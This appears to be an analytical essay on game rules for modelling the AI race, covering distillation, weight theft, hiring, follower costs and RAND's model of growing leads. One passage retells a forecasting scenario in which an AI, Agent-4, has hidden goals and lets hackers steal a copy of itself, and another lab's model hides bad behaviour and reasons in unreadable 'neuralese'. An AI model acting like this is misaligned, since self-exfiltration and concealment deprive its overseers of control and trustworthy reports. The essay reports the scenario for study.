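Distillation can take effect within a turn because developers can use a new teacher model quickly. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it announced about five weeks after Fable 5's release. If most of K3's training was complete before that release, the data could have contributed only to the final stages. The quarter is a guess, so the designer should also try a tenth.

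Distillation adds to know-how because the follower trains the student model itself and can reuse the teacher's answers for its next model. It brings the follower closer to the teacher but never past it, so the follower can overtake only through its own research. The cap prevents a player with few chips from making enormous gains just because it is far behind.

An open-weight model can also be used as a teacher, and nobody can block requests to it. With this rule, the third player in the previous section's example needs about four years, instead of more than seven, to build a better model than the open one it uses.

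A player that has stolen both weights and secrets can train the stolen model further, adding its own research to it each turn. This represents DeepCent's position in 2027. The theft doesn't speed up the player's research. If a designer wants a stolen model to do so, as it does in the scenario, that effect belongs in a separate rule about AI assistance that also applies to the victim.

To resolve a theft attempt, each side rolls a die. The thief adds its cyber power and the victim adds its security. The higher total wins, and the victim wins ties.

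| Victim's advantage before the roll | Chance that the theft succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| 1 point | 28% |
| 2 points | 17% |
| 3 points | 8% |

After a discovered theft, the victim could gain 2 points of security for the rest of the game. A thief that started on equal terms would then have a 17 percent chance of stealing again.

A leader could also defend the models it sells, paying 1 budget point a turn to halve the distillation rate from a quarter to an eighth. This is a smaller reduction than Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent, but that figure measures data rather than capability. Followers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as harder to stop than direct attacks. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that seem effective at first fail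 once the follower trains its model further.

Charging players for defences is also realistic. Anthropic reportedly gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away distillers, whose business came to trillions of tokens. Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts legitimate customers. O'Shei complains that developers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

### What a leader gains and gives up by withholding a model

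The leader's simplest defence against distillation is to keep its best model off the market. Suppose the leader sells a model that scores 160 and has just finished one that scores 168. The leader gains 8 points a turn from research. A foreign follower starts at 152 and gains 4 points a turn from research funded by its government.

If the leader sells each new model, the follower gains 4 points from distillation every turn (a quarter of the 16-point gap) and 4 from research, so it is still 16 points behind the leader whenever a new model comes out. If neither the leader nor anyone else sells anything better than the 160 model, distillation gives the follower 2 points in the first turn, half a point in the second and nothing after that.

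How much the leader loses by this depends on the competition. Under the earlier market rules, a lab earns 6 budget points a turn if it sells the best system, 4 if its system is within 10 points of the best, and nothing if it is further behind. It loses 1 point of research for every 2 budget points of income it loses. The table shows the results after four turns, or two years. In the cases with a second American lab, that lab sells undefended models that score 4 points below those the leader would have built with its full income.

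| Leader's choice | Second lab selling? | Leader's income | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell every new model | Yes or no | 24 | 200 | 184 | 16 |
| Withhold new models | No | 20 | 199 | 170.5 | 28.5 |
| Withhold new models | Yes | 4 | 193 | 181.3 | 11.7 |
| Sell with defences | No | 20 | 199 | 177.3 | 21.8 |
| Sell with defences | Yes | 20 | 199 | 181.3 | 17.7 |

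If the leader has no competitor, withholding its new model nearly doubles its lead and loses it only 4 budget points, because its old model still sells well. If a second lab is competing with it, withholding loses the leader 20 of its 24 budget points. The follower distils the second lab's models instead and ends up less than 3 points worse off. By the end, the second lab is at 196 and has overtaken the leader.

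Real distillers change teachers this way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills after safeguards got in the way, and moved to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A game should therefore let a government use a policy action to make all its labs defend their models. In the example, this would raise the leader's final lead from 17.7 points to 21.8.

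None of these choices prevents theft. Suppose the leader has no competitor and the follower steals its weights at the start of the fourth turn, when the leader has a model at 192. If the leader has been selling every model, the follower is at 176 and gains 16 points from the theft. If the leader has been withholding its models, the follower is at 166.5 and gains 25.5. The follower can run the stolen model immediately, but it would need more than three years of its own research to build a better one.

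Withholding therefore gives rivals a stronger reason to steal, and the best time to try depends on the leader's security. With no advantage on either side, a theft in the first turn has a 42 percent chance of gaining 16 points, or 6.7 points on average. By the fourth turn, the average gain rises to 10.6 points if the leader's security hasn't changed, but falls to 2.1 if the leader has added a point of security each turn. A leader who plans to keep its best models private should spend on security early, and a rival who sees this should try to steal before security rises further.

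## Writing rules for hiring and for the lower cost of following

Good security can keep a model's weights inside a lab, but researchers can still join a rival and use what they learned there, even if they take no files. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

### What a researcher brings that a paper doesn't

Papers mostly describe what worked. Someone who has spent two years at a leading lab also knows which promising ideas failed there. Suppose a lab can think of eight ways to fix a problem and only one works. Testing them one by one in random order takes 4.5 experiments on average to find it, or 2.5 if a new hire can rule out four that fail.

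Savings like this add up, because labs use most of their research compute (computing power) on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases this conclusion partly on the stock market filings of MiniMax and Z.ai. Both are followers, so even labs that are catching up do a lot of experimenting.

Experienced staff also know how to run a training job on thousands of chips for weeks. Chips fail and training sometimes becomes unstable, and someone who has seen this before can better judge whether to wait, restart or change a setting.

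Judgment about what to try next is probably the hardest thing to write down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) criticises economic models in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A game that represents researchers as identical dice rests on the same assumption.

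### The main moves of 2025 and 2026

After its Llama 4 models disappointed people in April 2025, Meta ran the most expensive recruitment drive. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* describes the hiring spree that followed, with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

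Other researchers left to start their own labs. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025 and raised $2 billion that July. The Next Web (2026) reports that by April 2026, five of the original founding group had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined xAI. The company still released a model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, so the departures had at most slowed it down and hadn't removed the knowledge it already had. Even with so many OpenAI veterans, the lab wasn't self-sufficient. Fortune (2026) reports that it used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, to generate some of Inkling's early training data.

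Moves from the United States to China are rarer, or at least less well documented. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in early 2025 to lead basic AI research. Yao Shunyu moved from OpenAI to Tencent and became its chief AI scientist in December 2025. Both employers already had large AI teams, so it is hard to tell what difference each hire made.

### Whether the hires helped Meta catch up

Meta is the best test of whether a lab can gain on its rivals by hiring. The new team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after the Scale AI deal. It ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index and was about four months behind OpenAI on Epoch's index. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) calls it the company's "most credible AI model yet", but also describes early research problems and internal politics.

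In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the best OpenAI and Anthropic models on a coding leaderboard, according to Fortune (2026). By September, Meta was saying it had caught up (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). In October, it released Muse Wonder, which topped or matched the leaders' latest models on the benchmarks Meta chose to publish. Independent tests were not yet available when *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) was published.

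Meta clearly improved its position, but the hires are only one possible cause. It also bought a large share of a data company and trained Muse Wonder in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. *Introducing Muse Spark* credits nine months of rebuilding Meta's training methods with reaching Llama 4 Maverick's level on less than a tenth of the compute. That gain may reflect what the new hires knew, but some of it was probably just Meta returning to the normal pace. By one estimate, the whole field now improves about that much in a year, and the two models were a year apart.

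For a game, the timing of hiring's effect is more useful than any estimate of its size. Meta took ten months to get from its recruitment drive to a competitive model, and about fifteen to say it had caught up. If turns last six months, a hire shouldn't produce a finished system in the same turn.

### Why following gets cheaper every year

A follower knows that its target is reachable, as o1's rivals did, and may have heard about some of the approaches that failed. It also needs less compute than the leader did, because training methods and data keep improving.

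Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary enormously:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a fall of 2 to 6 times a year.
- Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets about 2.5 times, though the one given most attention measures the compute needed to run a model.
- Epoch AI published a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. The author adds that the guess might depend on that morning's breakfast.
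- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a US nonprofit that works on AI risk, gets 16 or 60 times from the same data, depending on how one averages. Its author expects about 20 in the following year.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The lower figures come largely from the first stage of training and leave out later stages, where much recent progress has happened. MIRI directly measures what matters to a follower, which is how quickly the lowest cost of matching a capability falls once someone has reached it. But its result depends on a handful of models at each level, some of which were very inefficient to begin with. A designer could reasonably use 10 and also try 3 and 20.

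If compute requirements fall by a factor *F* each year, a follower *m* months behind needs

share of the leader's training compute = *F*^(−*m*/12).

| Lag | *F* = 3 | *F* = 10 | *F* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 month | 91% | 83% | 78% |
| 8 months | 48% | 22% | 14% |
| 12 months | 33% | 10% | 5% |

A lab one month behind the leader saves little by following, and the saving disappears once it catches up. The saving also depends on having better methods, which the follower must learn or invent. Moonshot's president said that a shortage of compute had forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency, so some of the fall in cost comes from the followers' own work.

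Chips also get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. With *F* at 10, this lowers the cost for the follower eight months behind from 22 percent of the leader's cost to about 17 percent.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. By the time a follower matches an eight-month-old model, it needs only about 7 percent of the compute that the leader is putting into its newest one. This may help explain how China's six leading AI firms keep competing with about 10 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, a figure from Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page. Some of them also have rich parent companies. The food delivery company Meituan matched OpenAI and Anthropic's February models with its LongCat-2.0, according to a July 2026 article in Fortune.

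### What it costs to match a leader

The most famous figure for training cost is $5.58 million, DeepSeek's estimate for V3 in late 2024, which covers only the final run. Live in the Future, an online publication, compares it with the $7.4 billion that DeepSeek raised in June 2026, enough for more than 1,300 such runs. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* says that when reporters put the cost of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at $4.6 million, the company's chief executive replied that the number wasn't official and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost. Meta's stake in Scale AI cost about 2,600 times as much as the V3 run, not counting pay for new researchers.

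The cost of imitation is more fully documented in older industries. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, summarises a study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They asked firms what it cost to imitate each product legally, from the first research to the factory and the marketing. On average, imitators spent about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. Competitors imitated around 60 percent of the patented products within four years. For 23 of the 33 products with data on patents, a patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20 percent, so patents usually gave the innovator little protection.

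Following therefore saved those firms about a third of the cost, far less than the 78 percent that an eight-month lag might save on a training run. The two figures are compatible because the final run is only part of a research budget. If it takes a quarter of the leader's budget and experiments take the rest, a follower that saves 78 percent on the final run and nothing on experiments still pays about 80 percent of what the leader spent. To get down to 65 percent, it would also have to skip about a fifth of the experiments, which seems plausible for a lab that has heard what worked elsewhere.

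If a leader takes a year to develop a model and a follower starts only when it comes out, the 70 percent figure means the follower finishes 8.4 months later, close to the current gap between the United States and China. The match is partly coincidence, since Chinese labs don't wait for an American release before they start work.

### What a follower needs before knowledge helps

Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity". In AI it consists of skilled staff and compute. A lab with neither could read every paper and hire a top researcher from the leading lab without getting any closer to the frontier.

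*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows how a lab with more compute can gain more from the same published idea. In small experiments, switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times more compute, the same switch made training 26 times as efficient, about four times the gain. The paper attributes most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that work better at larger scales. This conclusion relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, but its direction seems right.

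Finding new methods may take less compute than benefiting from them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips could have developed half of them. A small lab with good people can therefore invent useful things, so a game should limit what the lab can take from others but let its own research continue as normal.

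A single cap can cover every channel in this and the previous two sections:

know-how gained from others in a turn ≤ the player's own research in that turn.

This cap replaces the separate cap on distillation and also covers papers, stolen secrets, hires and the savings from following. Anything above the cap is lost, because knowledge goes stale if nobody can use it. A player with less than 2 points of research a turn gains no know-how from others. In early sessions of Intelligence Rising, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams without advanced research capacity had few useful actions and rarely affected the outcome, so this threshold mostly matters for marginal labs. The right to run an open or stolen model doesn't count towards the cap, since the player already needs enough chips to run it.

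With the cap, outside knowledge can at most double a player's progress. If the leader gains 8 points a turn, a follower with less than 4 points of its own research cannot narrow the gap in know-how while the leader keeps up that pace. A player with 4 points of research that steals secrets from a lab 16 points ahead gains 4 points from the theft instead of 8.

### Rules for hires and followers

Like the earlier cards, this one uses six-month turns. Each lab marks one of its talents as its senior researcher, and each talent is worth 1 point of research a turn.

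| | Hiring a senior researcher | Hiring other staff | Following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | One action and 4 budget points | One action and 2 budget points | None |
| Research capacity | 1 point a turn moves to the new employer at once | 1 point a turn moves to the new employer at once | No change |
| Know-how | A quarter of the gap to the old employer, once, next turn | None | Research costs 3.5% less for each point the player trails the best released model, up to 35% |

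The old employer keeps all its know-how, as Thinking Machines did, and promotes a new senior researcher after two turns. The delay stops a rich player from gaining a quarter of the gap every turn by hiring. The quarter is a guess, set lower than the half that a thief gains because one person knows only part of what a lab knows. Meta's experience isn't enough to determine the right number, so a designer should also try a tenth.

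To resolve an offer, the hirer rolls a die and succeeds on a 4 or higher, or on a 5 or higher if the hirer is more than 10 points behind the old employer. The hirer spends the budget points only if the offer succeeds. The roll is harder for a trailing hirer because Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that top researchers prefer to work with each other at the labs making the most exciting advances, a preference Meta had to offer very large sums to overcome.

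The 35 percent comes from Mansfield. It applies in full at 10 points, which is a lag of about eight and a half months at 14 points a year. Because the discount shrinks as the follower gets closer, the gap can settle at a stable size, which it can't under a flat discount. Suppose the leader gains 8 points a turn and the follower does 6 points of research:

| Gap at start of turn | Discount | What 6 points of research achieve |
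|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0 points |
| 2 points | 7% | 6.5 points |
| 5 points | 17.5% | 7.3 points |
| 7 points | 24.5% | 7.9 points |
| 10 points or more | 35% | 9.2 points |

The gap settles at just over 7 points, where the follower's progress equals the leader's. The gap settles only if the follower does more than 65 percent as much research as the leader, or 5.2 points in this case. Below that, even the full discount doesn't raise the follower's progress to the leader's, so the follower needs another channel.

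A designer who adds this discount should drop the point of know-how that rivals got from news of a new product, since both represent the benefit of knowing that something is possible. The cap prevents a similar problem with distillation. In the previous section, a follower with 4 points of research gained another 4 by distilling the leader's models and stayed 16 points behind. Adding the discount without a cap would shrink that gap to about 9 points, while adding it with the cap leaves the gap at 16.

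### When poaching only hurts the loser

In Intelligence Rising, firms often use their actions to recruit talent or poach it from competitors. Each talent only gives a firm a die to roll, so a hire from the most advanced lab helps the new employer as much as a hire from the weakest. The only extra reason to poach from the leader is to slow it down.

Suppose the leader is 16 points ahead and gains 8 points a turn, and the follower gains 6. The follower hires one senior researcher at the start. The table shows the gap after four turns, leaving out the price of the hire and every other channel:

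| Where the follower hires | Talent as a plain resource | Hire also brings know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24 points | 24 points |
| A third lab, level with the follower | 20 points | 20 points |
| The leader, which finds a replacement after one turn | 19 points | 15 points |
| The leader, which can't find a replacement | 16 points | 12 points |

If the rules treat talent as a plain resource, poaching from a leader that can replace its staff is barely better than hiring from the third lab. Players will then use recruitment to sabotage leaders that can't replace their staff, and the leader can likewise hire from the follower just to keep it slow. If hires also bring know-how, the follower has a good reason to pay more for the leader's staff, even if the leader replaces them the next day.

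The leader also has a reason to pay its staff to stay. Under a simple rule, a lab can spend 1 budget point a turn on retention, which raises the roll needed to hire from it by one. A close rival's chance of success then falls from 50 to 33 percent, and a distant rival's from 33 to 17 percent. Unlike withholding a model from customers, paying for retention protects the lead without giving up any sales.

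## Deciding when a lead may grow

In the rules so far, diffusion always works against the leader, and a lead grows only if the leader's extra research more than offsets it. Many forecasters expect advanced AI to change this, because being ahead could itself speed up the leader's research. A designer has to decide whether that can happen in the game and, if so, when it starts.

### How a lead can feed on itself

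The best-known way for a lead to grow is through AI that speeds up AI research. A lab uses its model to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, and so builds a better model sooner. Choosing what to try next is probably the hardest of these to automate, but models are improving at it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test that Anthropic based on difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

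A lead can also grow through use. A company whose AI does real work for thousands of customers sees where the AI fails and can train the next version on those failures. The better version then attracts more customers.

Finally, the lab with the best model earns the most money, which it spends on chips and data centres to build its next model. The earlier market rules already include a weak version of this loop, since the lab with the best system on sale can afford slightly more research than a close rival.

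Followers can copy some of these advantages more easily than others. Once a follower's model is as good as the leader's old one, the follower can use it to speed up its own research just as the leader did. Customers and chips are harder to get, because the leader may already have signed up the customers and bought the chips. Chips would matter more as AI took over the research. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, the player with more chips would keep pulling ahead.

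### What a month is worth when research speeds up

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses a progress multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up research. A lab has a multiplier of *N* if it achieves as much in one week with AI as it would in *N* weeks without it. At a multiplier of 10, a one-month lead equals ten months of progress without AI.

The multiplier covers only software, meaning better algorithms and data, not extra chips. If software provides half of ordinary progress, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only 5.5 times as fast.

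Faster research doesn't necessarily make a lag longer. Suppose a leader and two followers each gain 1 point a month, and both followers are a month behind. Once a lab scores 160, its AI speeds up its progress tenfold. The second follower has half as many chips, so it speeds up only fivefold.

| Month | Leader | Follower with equal chips | Follower with half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 159 | 159 |
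| 1 | 170 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 180 | 170 | 165 |
| 3 | 190 | 180 | 170 |

The follower with equal chips stays exactly one month behind, although the gap between its score and the leader's grows from 1 point to 10. The follower with half the chips is two months behind by month 3, and its lag grows by another half month each month. Acceleration makes any given lag worth more points, but the lag in months grows only if the follower gets less of a boost than the leader got at the same level.

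Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at four milestones. The median dates assume that a company builds the first superhuman coder in March 2027:

| Milestone | Median date | Progress multiplier | One month's lead in ordinary software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 2 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 21 years |
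| Superintelligence at every mental task | April 2028 | 2,000 | 167 years |

The last column overstates how decisive a short lead is, because each stage is also much harder than the one before. By their estimate, people working without AI would typically need 4 years for the first stage, 19 for the second and 95 for the third. With AI, each stage takes four or five months, so a lab one month behind would trail by about a quarter of a stage. China, at the eight-month lag suggested earlier as a starting position, would trail by almost two stages.

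These dates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the last milestone runs from June 2027 to after 2100, and they added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The AI Futures Project has since published a new model, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time a lab needs to retrain its models before it can benefit from better methods. This makes the fastest scenarios less likely.

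### A scenario with two rivals one month behind

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with a closer race. Two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only one month behind OpenBrain.

By the summer, OpenBrain's lead is growing. It is the first to have its AI reason in "neuralese", a dense internal code that is more efficient than written reasoning but unreadable to people. NeuroMorph soon does the same. Elaris has more computing power than its rivals, but its research suffers because it keeps its model's reasoning in readable text to protect its reputation for reliability. NeuroMorph later finds that its model is hiding bad behavior and raises the share of its computing power used for safety work from 4 to 9 percent, while OpenBrain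 devotes 3 percent. The followers fall behind partly because OpenBrain has better AI to help with its research and partly because they are more careful.

In May and June of the scenario, some executives want to keep their best models in-house and use the chips for research. Others reply that they can't keep building data centres without revenue and investment, and they win the argument.

In September, OpenBrain builds the first superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, which turns out to have goals of its own. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. NeuroMorph and Elaris merge, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. By November, China is ahead. The President then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead.

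The one-month lead grows but lasts less than a year. A theft, a merger and government orders end it, and ordinary diffusion plays little part. This is a single story with hand-picked events, so it can't show how likely such a reversal is. But it gives a designer a good reason to keep these actions available after a lead starts to grow.

### RAND's model of a growing lead

The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) offers the most detailed model of when a lead becomes self-reinforcing. It models two countries or blocs, a leader and a follower, to determine whether the gap between their incomes eventually closes or keeps growing. It assumes that AI can do any work people can do.

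Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in technology gap = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ (Δz − Δh)

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

The τ term applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. The symbols have these meanings, with the ranges that Sytsma used in the simulations:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
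|---|---|---|
| Δx | Technology gap: how much better the leader's AI is | |
| Δz | Deployment gap: how much more AI labor the leader uses in its economy | |
| Δh | Hardware gap: how much more capacity the leader has to run AI | |
| Δy | Income gap | |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth: negative if diffusion shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
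| λz | How quickly the follower catches up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

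The gaps are natural logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means the leader is about 10 percent ahead, and a gap of 4.6 means it is a hundred times ahead. If investment responds quickly, the income gap is the technology gap plus the deployment gap. If it responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to build up. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in this sum.

#### When a lead grows despite diffusion

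Suppose that λx and λz are both negative, so rivals copy technology and catch up in deployment, and that hardware is plentiful. A technology gap of 1 adds ρ to the deployment gap every year, while the follower's catch-up removes a share of it. If the technology gap stayed at 1, the deployment gap would settle at ρ divided by the size of λz. The leader's extra experience would then add β times that amount to the technology gap each year. The lead grows if this is more than diffusion removes, which happens when

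βρ > λxλz.

Sytsma gives parameters for several hypothetical futures, including one on each side of this threshold. In the "scaling wall" future, AI progress stalls and the leader learns little from use, with β = 0.05, ρ = 0.1 and λx = λz = −0.25. The left side is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is less than the right side, 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the lead shrinks.

In the "development flywheel", β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. The left side is 0.81 and the right side only 0.04, so the lead grows even though technology diffuses almost as fast as in the first case. The table works out the two cases for a leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, has no other head start and never runs short of hardware:

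| Years | Leader's technology relative to follower's, scaling wall | Leader's technology relative to follower's, flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 times as good | 1.10 times as good |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 23 |

Scarce hardware slows the flywheel but doesn't always stop it. When hardware is scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the chips to run, so the loop runs through income and investment. With fast investment, the lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the logarithmic gap takes about four and a half years to double instead of one, so most games would end before players noticed much difference.

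### What the simulations found

Sytsma simulated 4,000 races over 20 years, choosing the parameters at random from the ranges above. The head start lasted between three months and two years. The results below are percentages, with fast investment first and slow investment second:

| Length of head start | Gap eventually closes | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 / 24 | 46 / 39 |
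| 6 months | 20 / 22 | 53 / 45 |
| 12 months | 21 / 20 | 57 / 46 |
| 24 months | 22 / 20 | 62 / 58 |

A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This is because the feedback parameters in the equations determine whether a gap grows, while the head start mostly affects how large it gets by a given year.

In the remaining races, between 16 and 38 percent of the total, the lead was growing but hadn't reached a hundredfold. The leader's income in these races averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A designer could reasonably treat these as races without a durable lead, although Sytsma classes them as economically decisive.

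Self-reinforcing research, meaning a positive λx, was present in 96 percent of the races that reached a hundredfold gap. The loop through income and hardware accounted for nearly all the others, and only two came from the flywheel alone. A shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing research and about 14.5 years without it, though some leaders with it took only three. A game that covers one or two years would therefore end long before most of these leads reached a hundredfold gap.

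#### Trying to stop the leader

Sytsma then reran the races that had reached a hundredfold gap, letting the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows both its research and its use of AI. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years:

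| Policy | With self-reinforcing research | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it still delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing research and 6.9 years without it. Acting earlier helped, especially when research was self-reinforcing. In that case, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early.

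These figures don't apply directly to American limits on chip sales to China, because in the simulations the follower restricts the leader, not the other way around. A game in which China blockades Taiwan is closer to what Sytsma tested.

### How far the results depend on the chosen ranges

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so reading them as forecasts would be a mistake. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is above zero, so nearly two thirds of the races assume self-reinforcing research from the start. With the other ranges Sytsma chose, a positive λx always makes the lead grow. The gap could therefore close in at most 37.5 percent of races, and it did close in a little over half of those.

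The counts in the report make it possible to see what other assumptions would give. About 78 percent of races with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. Keeping everything else the same, the overall share depends heavily on how likely one thinks self-reinforcement is:

| Assumed chance of self-reinforcing research | Races that reach a hundredfold gap |
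|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (as in the simulations) | 51% |

The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals copy the rest. Software currently improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. But this calculation gives a fixed yearly addition to the gap, while λx is the yearly addition per unit of gap. The two match only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

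At the other end, diffusion may be too slow. With a λx of −0.30, half the technology gap would close in 2.3 years if nothing else affected it, compared with about six and a half months in Gan's calibration for frontier AI. If hardware is plentiful, about 86 percent of Sytsma's draws with a negative λx satisfy βρ > λxλz, but with Gan's half-life a little over a third would. Gan's rate is also a guess, but the difference shows how much the answer depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

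The ranges for β and ρ have even less support. Sytsma let both run from 0 to 1 because these effects are "entirely without empirical precedent". At the midpoints of those ranges, βρ is 0.25, more than twice the largest value λxλz can take when both are negative. If β and ρ never exceeded 0.2, most races without self-reinforcing research would end with the gap closing, at least when hardware is plentiful.

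The results for denial similarly depend on the effect size chosen for it. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which would bring only 12 percent of the positive draws below zero. A policy that lowered it by 0.30 would presumably look much better, but the report gives no evidence for either size. The 92.8 percent success rate without self-reinforcement comes from only about 80 races.

Sytsma's model has no alliances, third countries or AI accidents, and it measures income instead of military power. Its parameters stay fixed during a race, and innovation proceeds without sudden breakthroughs. Perhaps most importantly for a game, catch-up doesn't get stronger as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. Sytsma acknowledges most of these limits and describes the simulations as a way of finding patterns under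 deep uncertainty.

The model is still useful for designers because it separates the size of a lead from the forces acting on it, so a small lead can grow and a large one can shrink. However, it tracks only the gap between the sides, not the level each has reached, so a growing gap does not necessarily mean a growing lag in months.

### A closure rate that changes sign

To let a lead grow, the rule that closes a share of the gap each turn needs only a closure rate that turns negative past some threshold. The gap then grows each turn by a share of its current size, while below the threshold diffusion still shrinks it.

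The threshold for letting a lead grow should be a level of capability that the leader reaches, such as AI that can do most of a lab's research, rather than the size of the lead. If it were based on size, one lucky roll could give a lab a runaway lead even when both labs' AI does hardly any research.

For a game with six-month turns, the rule could be:

| Position | Closure rate |
|---|---|
| The leader hasn't reached the threshold | 40% |
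| The leader has reached it and the follower hasn't | −20% |
| Both have reached it | 40%, or still −20% if the leader has at least twice as many chips |

At −20 percent, the leader gains extra points equal to a fifth of the gap, while the follower advances only through its own research. The change takes effect in the turn after the leader reaches the threshold, because the lab needs time to train a model with its new methods. Suppose the leader's research adds 8 points a turn and the follower's adds 5. With a closure rate of 40 percent, the gap has settled at 7.5 points when the leader reaches the threshold:

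| Turns after the leader reaches the threshold | Gap if the follower has enough chips | Gap if the leader has twice as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 31.7 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 52.2 |

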